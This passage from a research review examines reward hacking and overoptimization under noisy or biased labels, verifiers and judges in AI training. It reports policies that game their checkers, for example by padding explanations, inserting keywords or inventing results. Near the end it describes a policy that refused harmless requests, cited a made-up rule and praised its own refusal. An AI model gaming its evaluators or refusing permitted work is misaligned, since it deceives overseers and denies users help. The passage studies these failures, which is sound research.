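Aouad and colleagues then ran an experiment like the 2022 one with newer models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and the policy that wrote the responses had 4 billion. The prompts came from a public chat site where users compare models, and about a third concerned programming. In the main runs, the response with the higher gold score always won the comparison, so those runs measure learning error.

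They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and optimized against it with best-of-n, using up to 8,192 samples (about 8 nats), on 128 new prompts. For each dataset size M, they recorded the peak gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height and a line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not a significant difference. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. With the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. Under either fit, each tenfold increase in labels raises the peak by a roughly constant or slightly shrinking amount.

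They got the same result without training a policy. Instead, they imitated an ideal reinforcement learning run by giving each of the 8,192 sampled responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. The gold scores for single prompts were also not quite normally distributed, since all four prompts they examined had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The law still fit, which suggests that it does not depend closely on the model's assumptions. However, the fits leave the starting level and the slope free, so they test the shape of the law but not the ceiling itself.

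Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the gain may come from the variety of prompts, and a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might see a smaller gain.

### Random error in the scores

Suppose now that the labels contain mistakes, and that these leave random errors in the reward model's scores. As noted earlier, independent and normally distributed noise slows the rise in gold reward without reversing it. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after the statistical tendency of extreme measurements to lie closer to the average when someone measures again. If X is a response's gold reward and Z the error, both with average zero, a response with proxy score c has an expected gold reward of

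c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. The error Z is independent of the gold reward X, so the covariance of X and X + Z is Var(X), which gives the formula.

The formula also shows how much flatter the curve becomes. If the error has the same variance as the gold reward, the slope is one half, but the proxy scores are √2 times as spread out as the gold rewards. Best-of-n therefore reaches about 71% of the gold reward that a perfect reward model would give at the same distance. In the best-of-n formula, the highest possible α falls from 1.41 to 1.0 and β stays at zero, so the policy needs twice the KL divergence to reach the same gold reward.

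The formula assumes normal errors, and its conclusion can fail without them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*) proved that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the error is independent of gold reward and light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, relaxing the KL penalty lets gold reward grow without limit, provided gold reward has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward while staying close to its starting point and gaining almost no gold reward.

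Suppose one response in 10,000 gets a score of 1,000 by mistake. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats from the original policy. The other 99% of its responses are unchanged. Selecting responses with ever higher scores also fails. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold reward, nearly all the highest scores are mistakes, and average gold reward falls back to where it started. So independent random error can make gold reward rise and then fall if it occasionally produces a very large mistake.

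Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one small and one with 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings of text found little to exploit. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but the experiment measured scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues also think real errors probably depend on the gold reward, in which case the guarantee for light-tailed errors would not hold. The overoptimization others have observed in such reward models is therefore probably due less to independent noise than to errors that follow particular features of the responses.

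### Random mistakes in the labels

Unlike noise in a score, most random label flips cancel, because the reward model learns from thousands of labels at once. Diochnos (2026) explains in a survey, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, that this happens because random noise preserves the expected ordering of the candidate rules a model could learn. If a rule is wrong on a share r of the pairs, and a share e of the labels are flipped at random, the rule disagrees with a share e + (1 − 2e)r of the labels. With 25% of labels flipped, two rules that are wrong on 10% and 20% of pairs disagree with 30% and 35% of the labels. The better rule still looks better, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 5, so it takes more labels to see the difference.

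Aouad and colleagues' theorem leads to the same conclusion about overoptimization. They let the labels vary at random, so the better response usually wins but may lose, especially when the two are close. The ceiling stays the same. To get near it, they compare each response with many others and rank responses by the share of comparisons they win. This ranking converges to the correct order as the number of comparisons grows. Noise changes how close to the ceiling a policy is guaranteed to get, but not the square-root-logarithmic form.

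In their noisy experiments, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the ones the gold model would have given without randomness. The height of the peak still followed the law, though the fit was slightly looser, at 95.1% for the smallest proxy and 96.3% for the proxy with 1.7 billion parameters. They suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. They fitted the law only to the peak's height, so they have no formula for how far random mistakes move the peak.

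This kind of noise also does fairly little harm given how many labels are wrong, because most of the errors are on pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the worse response makes little difference. The result would probably be worse if a third of all labels were wrong regardless of how obvious the right answer was.

### Ensembles and flipped labels

The experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* comes closer to that harsher case. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences provided the gold reward and scored pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, Coste, Anwar and colleagues mislabeled 25% of the pairs, because human annotators often disagree at least that much. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with best-of-n, using up to 12,500 samples, and with 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

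They tested whether an ensemble, a group of reward models that score each response together, resists overoptimization better than a single reward model. They trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They then combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimization takes the average, worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts from the average a penalty that grows with the disagreement among the five.

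With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when 25% of them were wrong. With noisy labels, the mean ensemble still overoptimized, while the other two did not. One member's wildly high score for a response raises the average but not the lowest score.

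The increase from 30% to 75% overstates the benefit of ensembles under noise. Both percentages are relative to a single reward model's score, and the same improvement is a larger percentage of a lower score. When Coste and colleagues compared responses directly, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat the single reward models on 57% of prompts with clean labels and 58% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times larger to do the same, which lowered performance considerably. Ensembles also helped when 35% of the labels were wrong, at every dataset size tested, and with a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy.

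Random label flips can also make gold reward fall earlier in optimization. Coste and colleagues used labels with 25% noise to reproduce Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves, because without noise they found overoptimization difficult to observe within 12,500 samples. This observation is informal, but the policy, gold model and range of optimization were the same with and without noise.

This seems to conflict with the argument that random flips cancel out. The flips probably cancel only when there are enough labels and the reward model averages over them. Coste and colleagues made five passes over the data, which gave each reward model a chance to fit some of the flipped labels individually and so learn false patterns. Like any other learning error, these patterns make the reward model overrate some responses, and optimization finds those responses. The disagreement within the ensembles fits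 this explanation. When the labels were noisy, the five models disagreed much more from the start, and their disagreement grew about 2.5 times as the policy trained against their average. With a penalty on disagreement, the disagreement grew by only about 20%.

The five single reward models also behaved differently, although they were trained on the same labels. With clean labels, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. So with labels and size fixed, the random seed can determine whether gold reward declines over a given range of optimization. If an experiment compares one reward model trained on good labels with one trained on poor labels, a difference caused by the seed could look like an effect of the labels.

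Ensembles can't repair a flaw in the gold standard, as the sample answers show. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model named the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policies trained against conservative ensembles gave more sensible answers, but the four answers from the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods put the same airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles from the city.

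### What a correct label is worth

Random flips shrink the signal in labels by a predictable amount, so we can estimate how many more labels would make up for them. Suppose that, with clean labels, the better response in some type of pair would win a comparison with probability q. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the new probability as (1 − 2e)q + e. The lead over an even split, q − ½, is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so each noisy label carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one.

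*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) gives an upper bound on how many labels a majority vote needs to find the right answer. In a group where 60% of clean labels are positive and 40% are negative, about 150 labels are enough for 95% confidence. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the bound rises to about 600.

| Share of labels flipped | Information left per label | Noisy labels needed to match one clean label |
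| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 35% | 9% | 11 |
| 40% | 4% | 25 |

This is a rule of thumb, since the bounds behind it are loose and concern classification, and nobody has checked that reward models follow it exactly. It suggests that better oversight helps most when the error rate is high. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 35% more than doubles the value of each label, while cutting it from 10% to 5% raises that value by only about a quarter.

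The rule also helps to judge the common remedy of asking several people to label the same pair. In the Reddit experiment, a majority of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeler. If the researchers' judgment was right, the three votes together carried about 1.5 times the information of one at three times the price, so the money would have been better spent on labeling new pairs. If three labelers were each right 72% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 81% of the time, so either the labelers shared some mistakes or the researchers made some of their own.

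Combining the rule with Aouad and colleagues' ceiling gives a rough estimate of how much a more accurate overseer can raise the peak. Suppose a new form of oversight cuts random mistakes from 25% to 10%, and p is again 0.01. With 300,000 labels, the ceiling rises from about 3.8σ to 4.1σ, or 6%. With 3,000 labels, it rises from about 2.4σ to 2.7σ, or 15%. In both cases the useful KL budget grows by a little under 1 nat. The theorem does not show that noise lowers the ceiling, so these figures assume that noisy labels are equivalent to a smaller number of clean ones. They still suggest that removing random mistakes delays overoptimization only modestly, and that the benefit is greatest when labels are scarce.

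Real labels appear to contain a lot of noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. By the rule of thumb, the set would be worth fewer than 16,000 clean comparisons. But the rule assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every comparison, and people disagree most on complex or ambiguous prompts. Labels on clear cases are therefore more accurate than average, while labels on the hardest cases may be close to random. Some of the apparent noise may also be real differences in taste, which more careful labeling would not remove.

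The choice between a few expensive labels and many cheap ones also depends on price. If mistakes are random, cheap labels are the better purchase whenever their price, as a fraction of a perfect label's, is below (1 − 2e)², where e is their error rate. At a tenth of the price, for example, they are better as long as fewer than about 34% are wrong. This holds for any budget.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found that the best mix of labels depends on the budget. They trained language models on two-way classification tasks, such as science questions, with correct labels at a notional price of $1 and labels from a small, unreliable model at $0.10. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256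 and $512, and buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024.

The cheap labels stopped being worth their price once the model had learned what it could from them. After that, another cheap label added almost nothing, whereas a correct label could still fix mistakes the model had learned from the cheap ones. These mistakes came from another model, so many were probably not random, and buying more of the same labels would only have repeated them.

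Larger models needed fewer labels and did better with correct ones. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Mallen and Belrose's cheap labels were right 70% of the time. By the rule of thumb, they should provide 1.6 times as much information per dollar as correct labels. Yet GPT-4o mini, the most capable model they trained, reached 92% accuracy with only ten correct labels, and they found no budget at which cheap labels were the better choice. The model probably already knew most of the answers and needed only a few examples to show what the task was. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also have contributed, since it works differently from the method used for the other models.

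If the same holds for reward models, label accuracy will become more valuable relative to label quantity as reward models grow. Mallen and Belrose trained classifiers but never optimized a policy against them. Their results therefore show which labels make a model more accurate, but higher accuracy does not guarantee a later peak.

At the lower end of the range where a mixture of cheap and correct labels was best, they got better results by training the model on the cheap labels first, then buying correct labels for the examples it was least sure about. This requires pausing training while someone labels those examples.

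Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, studied a related choice in statistical estimation. Two AI models guess an answer, and a person can either say which guess is closer or, at a higher price, supply the true answer. The researchers prove that without some true answers, the estimate does not converge to the right value, however many comparisons the person makes. Adding comparisons is worthwhile only if they provide enough information for their price.

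## When the overseer is wrong in a consistent direction

Random mistakes cancel out over many labels, but an overseer can also make the same mistake every time. A labeler may always prefer the more polished of two answers, or a judge model may accept any derivation that sounds confident. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to reward polish or confidence as readily as quality.

Most experiments on this problem don't use a reward model. A judge or verifier scores each response directly, so any gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward is label error rather than learning error. The main exception, an experiment on judges that reason before scoring, is described last.

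### Why more labels do not help

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is right or wrong. They call it systematic if the chance also depends on the response's content, for example on a keyword or on how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

Suppose two overseers each get 25% of comparisons wrong. One makes mistakes at random, and a reward model trained on enough of its labels will still rank every pair correctly. The other is always wrong on the quarter of pairs in which the worse answer is better written. A reward model trained on its labels will learn to rank those pairs wrongly, and more labels will reinforce the error.

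The difference also appears in the math of verifiers that simply approve or reject. Suppose a verifier approves bad responses with probability a and rejects good ones with probability b. A good response then receives an average reward of 1 − b, and a bad one receives a. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant, which compares several responses to the same prompt, so only the difference between these averages, 1 − a − b, matters. If both error rates are e, the difference is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips shrink the signal in comparison labels. As long as the difference is positive, good responses receive more reward on average than bad ones, so training moves in the right direction, only more slowly.

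With systematic errors, a and b vary from one kind of response to another. If the verifier always approves wrong answers with a certain feature, a equals 1 for those answers, and they receive at least as much reward as correct ones even if the average error rate is tiny.

Optimization then increases the error. Suppose the feature appears in 1% of a policy's answers to mathematics problems. On a problem the policy cannot solve, only answers with the feature earn any reward, so the policy learns only to use the feature more. The feature also earns reward on every problem, while a correct method solves only some. As the policy uses the feature more often, the verifier's error rate rises above the rate the developer measured before training.

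Adding more judges helps less when they make similar mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, nine leading models used as judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

### Approving bad work and rejecting good work

Egashira and colleagues studied both directions of error by deliberately adding errors to an exact arithmetic checker. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract long decimals, and the correct answer served as the gold reward.

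Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Systematic rejection had a similar effect. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common layout, the policies first learned to avoid the layout and then reached nearly the same accuracy as policies trained with an exact verifier.

Approving wrong answers systematically did more damage, though how much varied widely. When the verifier approved answers close to the right one, the policies improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer earned approval, so the policies had little left to learn from. When the verifier approved anything containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. With a polite opening word, the policies added it and otherwise kept working through the arithmetic. With a word associated with programming, they began to write code-like text with an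 invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy leveled off at 64.3% with the polite word and fell to 0.6% with the programming word, compared with 85.6% with an exact verifier.

The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer caused only a plateau, while a verifier with an asymmetric tolerance caused a collapse despite making fewer errors. A plausible reason is that training moves a policy's answers toward the middle of the range the verifier accepts, which is still the right answer when the tolerance is symmetric.

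Wrongful rejection does less damage than wrongful approval. The policy can learn to avoid answers that the verifier wrongly rejects, which makes the verifier more accurate as training continues, whereas wrongful approval leads the policy to produce more of the wrongly approved answers and makes the verifier less accurate.

Rejecting good work still does harm, especially on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that judged solutions without a reference answer and rejected 49% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An overseer that rejects whatever it cannot follow may therefore remove the training signal on hard problems, where scalable oversight is supposed to provide it.

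### Errors the policy never finds

A wrongful approval matters only if the policy produces an answer that triggers it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the policy produces such answers matters more than how often a verifier errs. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy did not exploit a planted error that worked only half the time. In another study in the review, faulty tests let some wrong programs pass. These tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.20, and the rewarded mistakes did not become more common over 800 steps.

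*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a policy trained against a deliberately flawed judge produced only five answers of the relevant kind in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw. In another study, which planted eight biases in judges, policies found six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two.

The policy cannot control some systematic errors, such as a wrong answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The decline was gradual, but a correction designed for random noise did not fix it, even when the researchers supplied the true error rate.

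### Which direction does more harm?

The formula above treats random wrongful approvals and random wrongful rejections as equivalent. A verifier that approves 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones has the same value of 1 − a − b as a verifier with the rates swapped. But in one code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, wrongful approvals did more harm. When 1 − a − b was 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 if most errors were wrongful approvals and 16.0 if most were wrongful rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, however, found random rejections more damaging on grade-school mathematics.

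*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies the question in a setting where a program can compute the true reward of every response. In its task, access rules allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features of the request, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model then explains which features led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that settle each decision. The exact reward combines precision, the share of the cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites.

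They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and, in separate runs, against seven types of flawed verifier. The exact verifier scored every response in all runs. The model started at 0.731 on new access rules, and training against the exact verifier raised its score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature got full marks. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and a late example cites eight features where three settle the decision. The flawed verifier scored the final policy at 0.940, while the policy's true reward had fallen to 0.667. A verifier that measured recall without precision led to the same behavior, with a score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

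Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. They measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also counted the training steps that provided a learning signal, because GRPO gets none when every response in a group gets the same score. For a given amount of selection error in those steps, optimistic verifiers reduced true reward 2.3 times as much as pessimistic ones.

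Optimistic verifiers did not necessarily do more damage overall. The recall verifier and a verifier with 15% random noise had nearly the same selection error on a set of test explanations, 0.132 and 0.143. Their policies were also about equally good at the end, at 0.692 for the recall verifier and 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs with the noisy one. However, the recall verifier gave every response in the group the same score in half of its steps, so it did similar damage in half as many useful steps. With 30% noise, true reward ended at 0.641, as low as with the padding verifier.

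The direction of the error does affect whether a developer can notice a problem. With 15% noise, the verifier's average score at the end of the first run was about 0.5, below the true reward, so the developer would have known that something was wrong. The optimistic verifiers gave almost perfect scores to policies that had become worse.

Most of the pessimistic verifiers were noisy, so the study contains little evidence about systematic rejection. The clearest case is a verifier that used outdated access rules with one rule missing. It scored explanations too low but ranked them nearly correctly, and policies trained with it ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact verifier. Training with a language model judge, whose rankings the researchers had already found to be mostly right, also ended close to the exact verifier's result, at 0.865. An overseer that is consistently too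 strict or too lenient therefore does little harm if its ranking is sound.

A second implementation with other models and settings reproduced the direction of these effects but not their size. The padding verifier reduced true reward in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The reductions ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Optimistic verifiers were again worse on the adjusted measure, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

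### A weak and a strong verifier with the same policy

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most direct evidence on whether a better overseer moves the peak. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

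The gold reward came from three stronger models from different companies. They used the same rubrics and credited a criterion only if all three agreed that the answer met it. Within each subject, the training runs differed only in the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the table, the agreement rates and wrongful approvals were measured before training, and a new credit is a criterion that the verifier had not credited 25 steps earlier.

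| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel, medical and science | 83% and 76% | 92% and 92% |
| Wrongful approvals as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% and 19.8% | 4.8% and 5.5% |
| New credits the whole panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the whole panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
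| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

HealthBench is a separate test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and a different model, GPT-4.1, graded it. Both medical runs started at 0.214. The strong-verifier run peaked later than the weak-verifier run, gained about a third more, and lost only 3% of its gain by step 450. The weak-verifier run lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, but their scores give 19%.) The weak verifier's scores kept rising until the end, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

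Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. They counted training steps and did not measure KL divergence, so the strong verifier's peak came later in training but not necessarily further from the starting policy. The two verifiers are also different models, so they may differ in more than accuracy.

The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They used an F1 score, which balances the errors on passes and on fails, with 100 for perfect agreement. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier about 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. The strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members checking it did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may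 have been correct.

The weak verifier wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same types of mistake in almost identical proportions, which barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. The verifier credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, credited a claim that the answer never stated outright, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

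They also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as training succeeds. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. A developer without a gold reward could use this gap to decide when to stop training.

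### When the standard itself leaves something out

A verifier that applies a rubric correctly can still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues asked panels of the same three models to compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the final medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

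The judges without a rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers also became nearly three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on accuracy or the absence of a fault. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. Nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics, so the link between this imbalance and the decline is only a correlation.

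This is label error too, though a more careful verifier can't remove it. It also casts some doubt on the HealthBench result, because HealthBench's rubrics mostly reward the presence of content. The judges without a rubric rated HealthBench answers from the model trained with the strong verifier 0.24 points lower overall than the untrained model's. Better verification still helped by their standard. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

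In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding only citations, legal vocabulary and length, and ignoring correctness. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. Part of this came from a limit of 256 tokens per response, which the long answers often reached before the final line.

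### Judge accuracy or the gap to the policy?

There are two views of what determines how quickly and how far a policy exploits its judge. One is that it depends only on the judge's accuracy, so a good overseer stays good as policies keep improving. The other is that it depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's, so a judge good enough for a weak policy fails against a strong one. Scalable oversight would then require judges to improve as fast as policies do.

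*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash quickly learned to exploit a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and exploited an even weaker judge sooner. This result fits both the view that the gap between policy and judge matters and the view that the judge's accuracy matters, because using a weaker judge lowers accuracy and widens the gap. The paper's remedy is to strengthen the judge with a debate between two models.

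*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, using eight judges. The experiments covered 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs each. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes" when asked whether the solution was right. The correct answers served as the gold standard.

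Wang measured a judge's accuracy before training as the probability that it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. Wang measured how thoroughly a policy fooled the judge by the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, rescaled so that 0 is the share before training and 1 means it accepts them all. The table gives the average over steps 101 to 150 for the smaller policy.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | How thoroughly the policy fooled it |
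| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Policies fooled the more accurate judges less. Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family of models, policies also fooled the larger judge less, but judges of similar size differed across families. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended anywhere between 0.37 and 0.85, so a developer cannot choose a judge by parameter count alone.

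Wang specified two comparisons of exploitation speed in advance. One compared the smaller policy paired with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge against the larger policy paired with the 7-billion one. The first pair has the wider gap between judge and policy, measured by either parameters or skill on the task. Exploitation started 3.5 times sooner in that pair, though it should have started no sooner if the gap determined the speed. The other comparison gave a result in the same direction.

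This is weak evidence against the gap view. Across all 12 of Wang's combinations, neither accuracy nor the gap reliably predicted the speed, and the data could not separate the two. The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one combination, so the study barely tests the situation that worries oversight researchers, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. The exception paired a 0.6-billion-parameter judge with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did and came from a different model family.

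The two views are also hard to separate because a judge's accuracy depends on whose answers it judges. Four of Wang's judges scored solutions from both policies, and all four were less accurate on the larger policy's solutions. The 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, for example, dropped from 0.76 to 0.70. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger effect outside reinforcement learning, where the share of wrong solutions that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. If accuracy is measured on the current policy's answers, it already includes part of the gap.

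A cleaner test keeps the judge fixed and changes only the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with the weak medical verifier and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In all three runs, the share of new credits that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies achieved higher gold reward but did not exploit the verifier noticeably more. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the policy mattered somewhat. Their padding verifier did almost no damage to one poorly prepared model, but clearly damaged it after further preparation had raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764. A policy may need some minimum skill to exploit an error, while skill beyond that may make little difference.

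Together, these experiments suggest that the judge's accuracy is the better predictor for policies of up to 32 billion parameters. This may not hold for policies far more capable than their overseers.

Wang's study also shows that exploitation can happen without any peak to delay. Accuracy on new problems, measured on each policy's most likely answers, never rose by more than 4 points with any combination of policy and judge, which is within the margin of error. With the weakest judges it fell, in one case from 33% to 2%, while with the 7-billion Qwen judge it stayed level. To test the training method, Wang trained the same policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so its lack of progress is weak evidence about the judges. A better judge prevented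 losses here, but the experiment cannot show whether it would raise a peak.

### Judges that reason before they score

Letting a judge reason in writing before it gives a verdict is one way to make it more accurate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general instructions, which have no correct answer to check against. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Unlike the judges in the other studies, the judges in this one were first trained on about 164,000 of the gold judge's scores, so learning error is also present, although the labels themselves contain no error by the gold judge's standard.

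They compared judges that scored immediately (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) with judges that reasoned first (4 and 8 billion). With every judge that scored immediately, the gold reward eventually fell while the judge's own scores approached the maximum. Larger immediate-scoring judges generally delayed the fall and raised the gold reward's peak, in line with Gao and colleagues' results on larger reward models. Neither a KL penalty nor giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each instruction prevented the fall.

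With reasoning judges trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, the gold reward kept rising, and it rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps. Agreement with the gold judge on fixed examples would not have predicted this. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement, slightly below the 87.8 of the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first. With reasoning judges trained only on the scores, the gold reward rose and then fell, as it did with the other judges.

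Liu and colleagues then read the responses. The policy they examined most closely had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add text praising the refusal. All 100 examples they inspected followed this pattern. The gold judge rated these responses highly, although they were useless to the person asking. This systematic error in the gold standard had made it look as though there was no overoptimization.

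Other judges made the same error. On a public creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the same policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy had only 8 billion parameters and had trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge, yet its tricks worked on much larger models that were not used in its training.

A judge that closely imitates the gold judge probably inherits its errors, and a policy that optimizes against the imitation can find them. This would explain why training on the gold judge's reasoning removed the visible decline. The training made the judge a better copy, so less of the policy's reward came from differences between the two judges and more came from errors they shared. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

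## Labels collected while the policy trains

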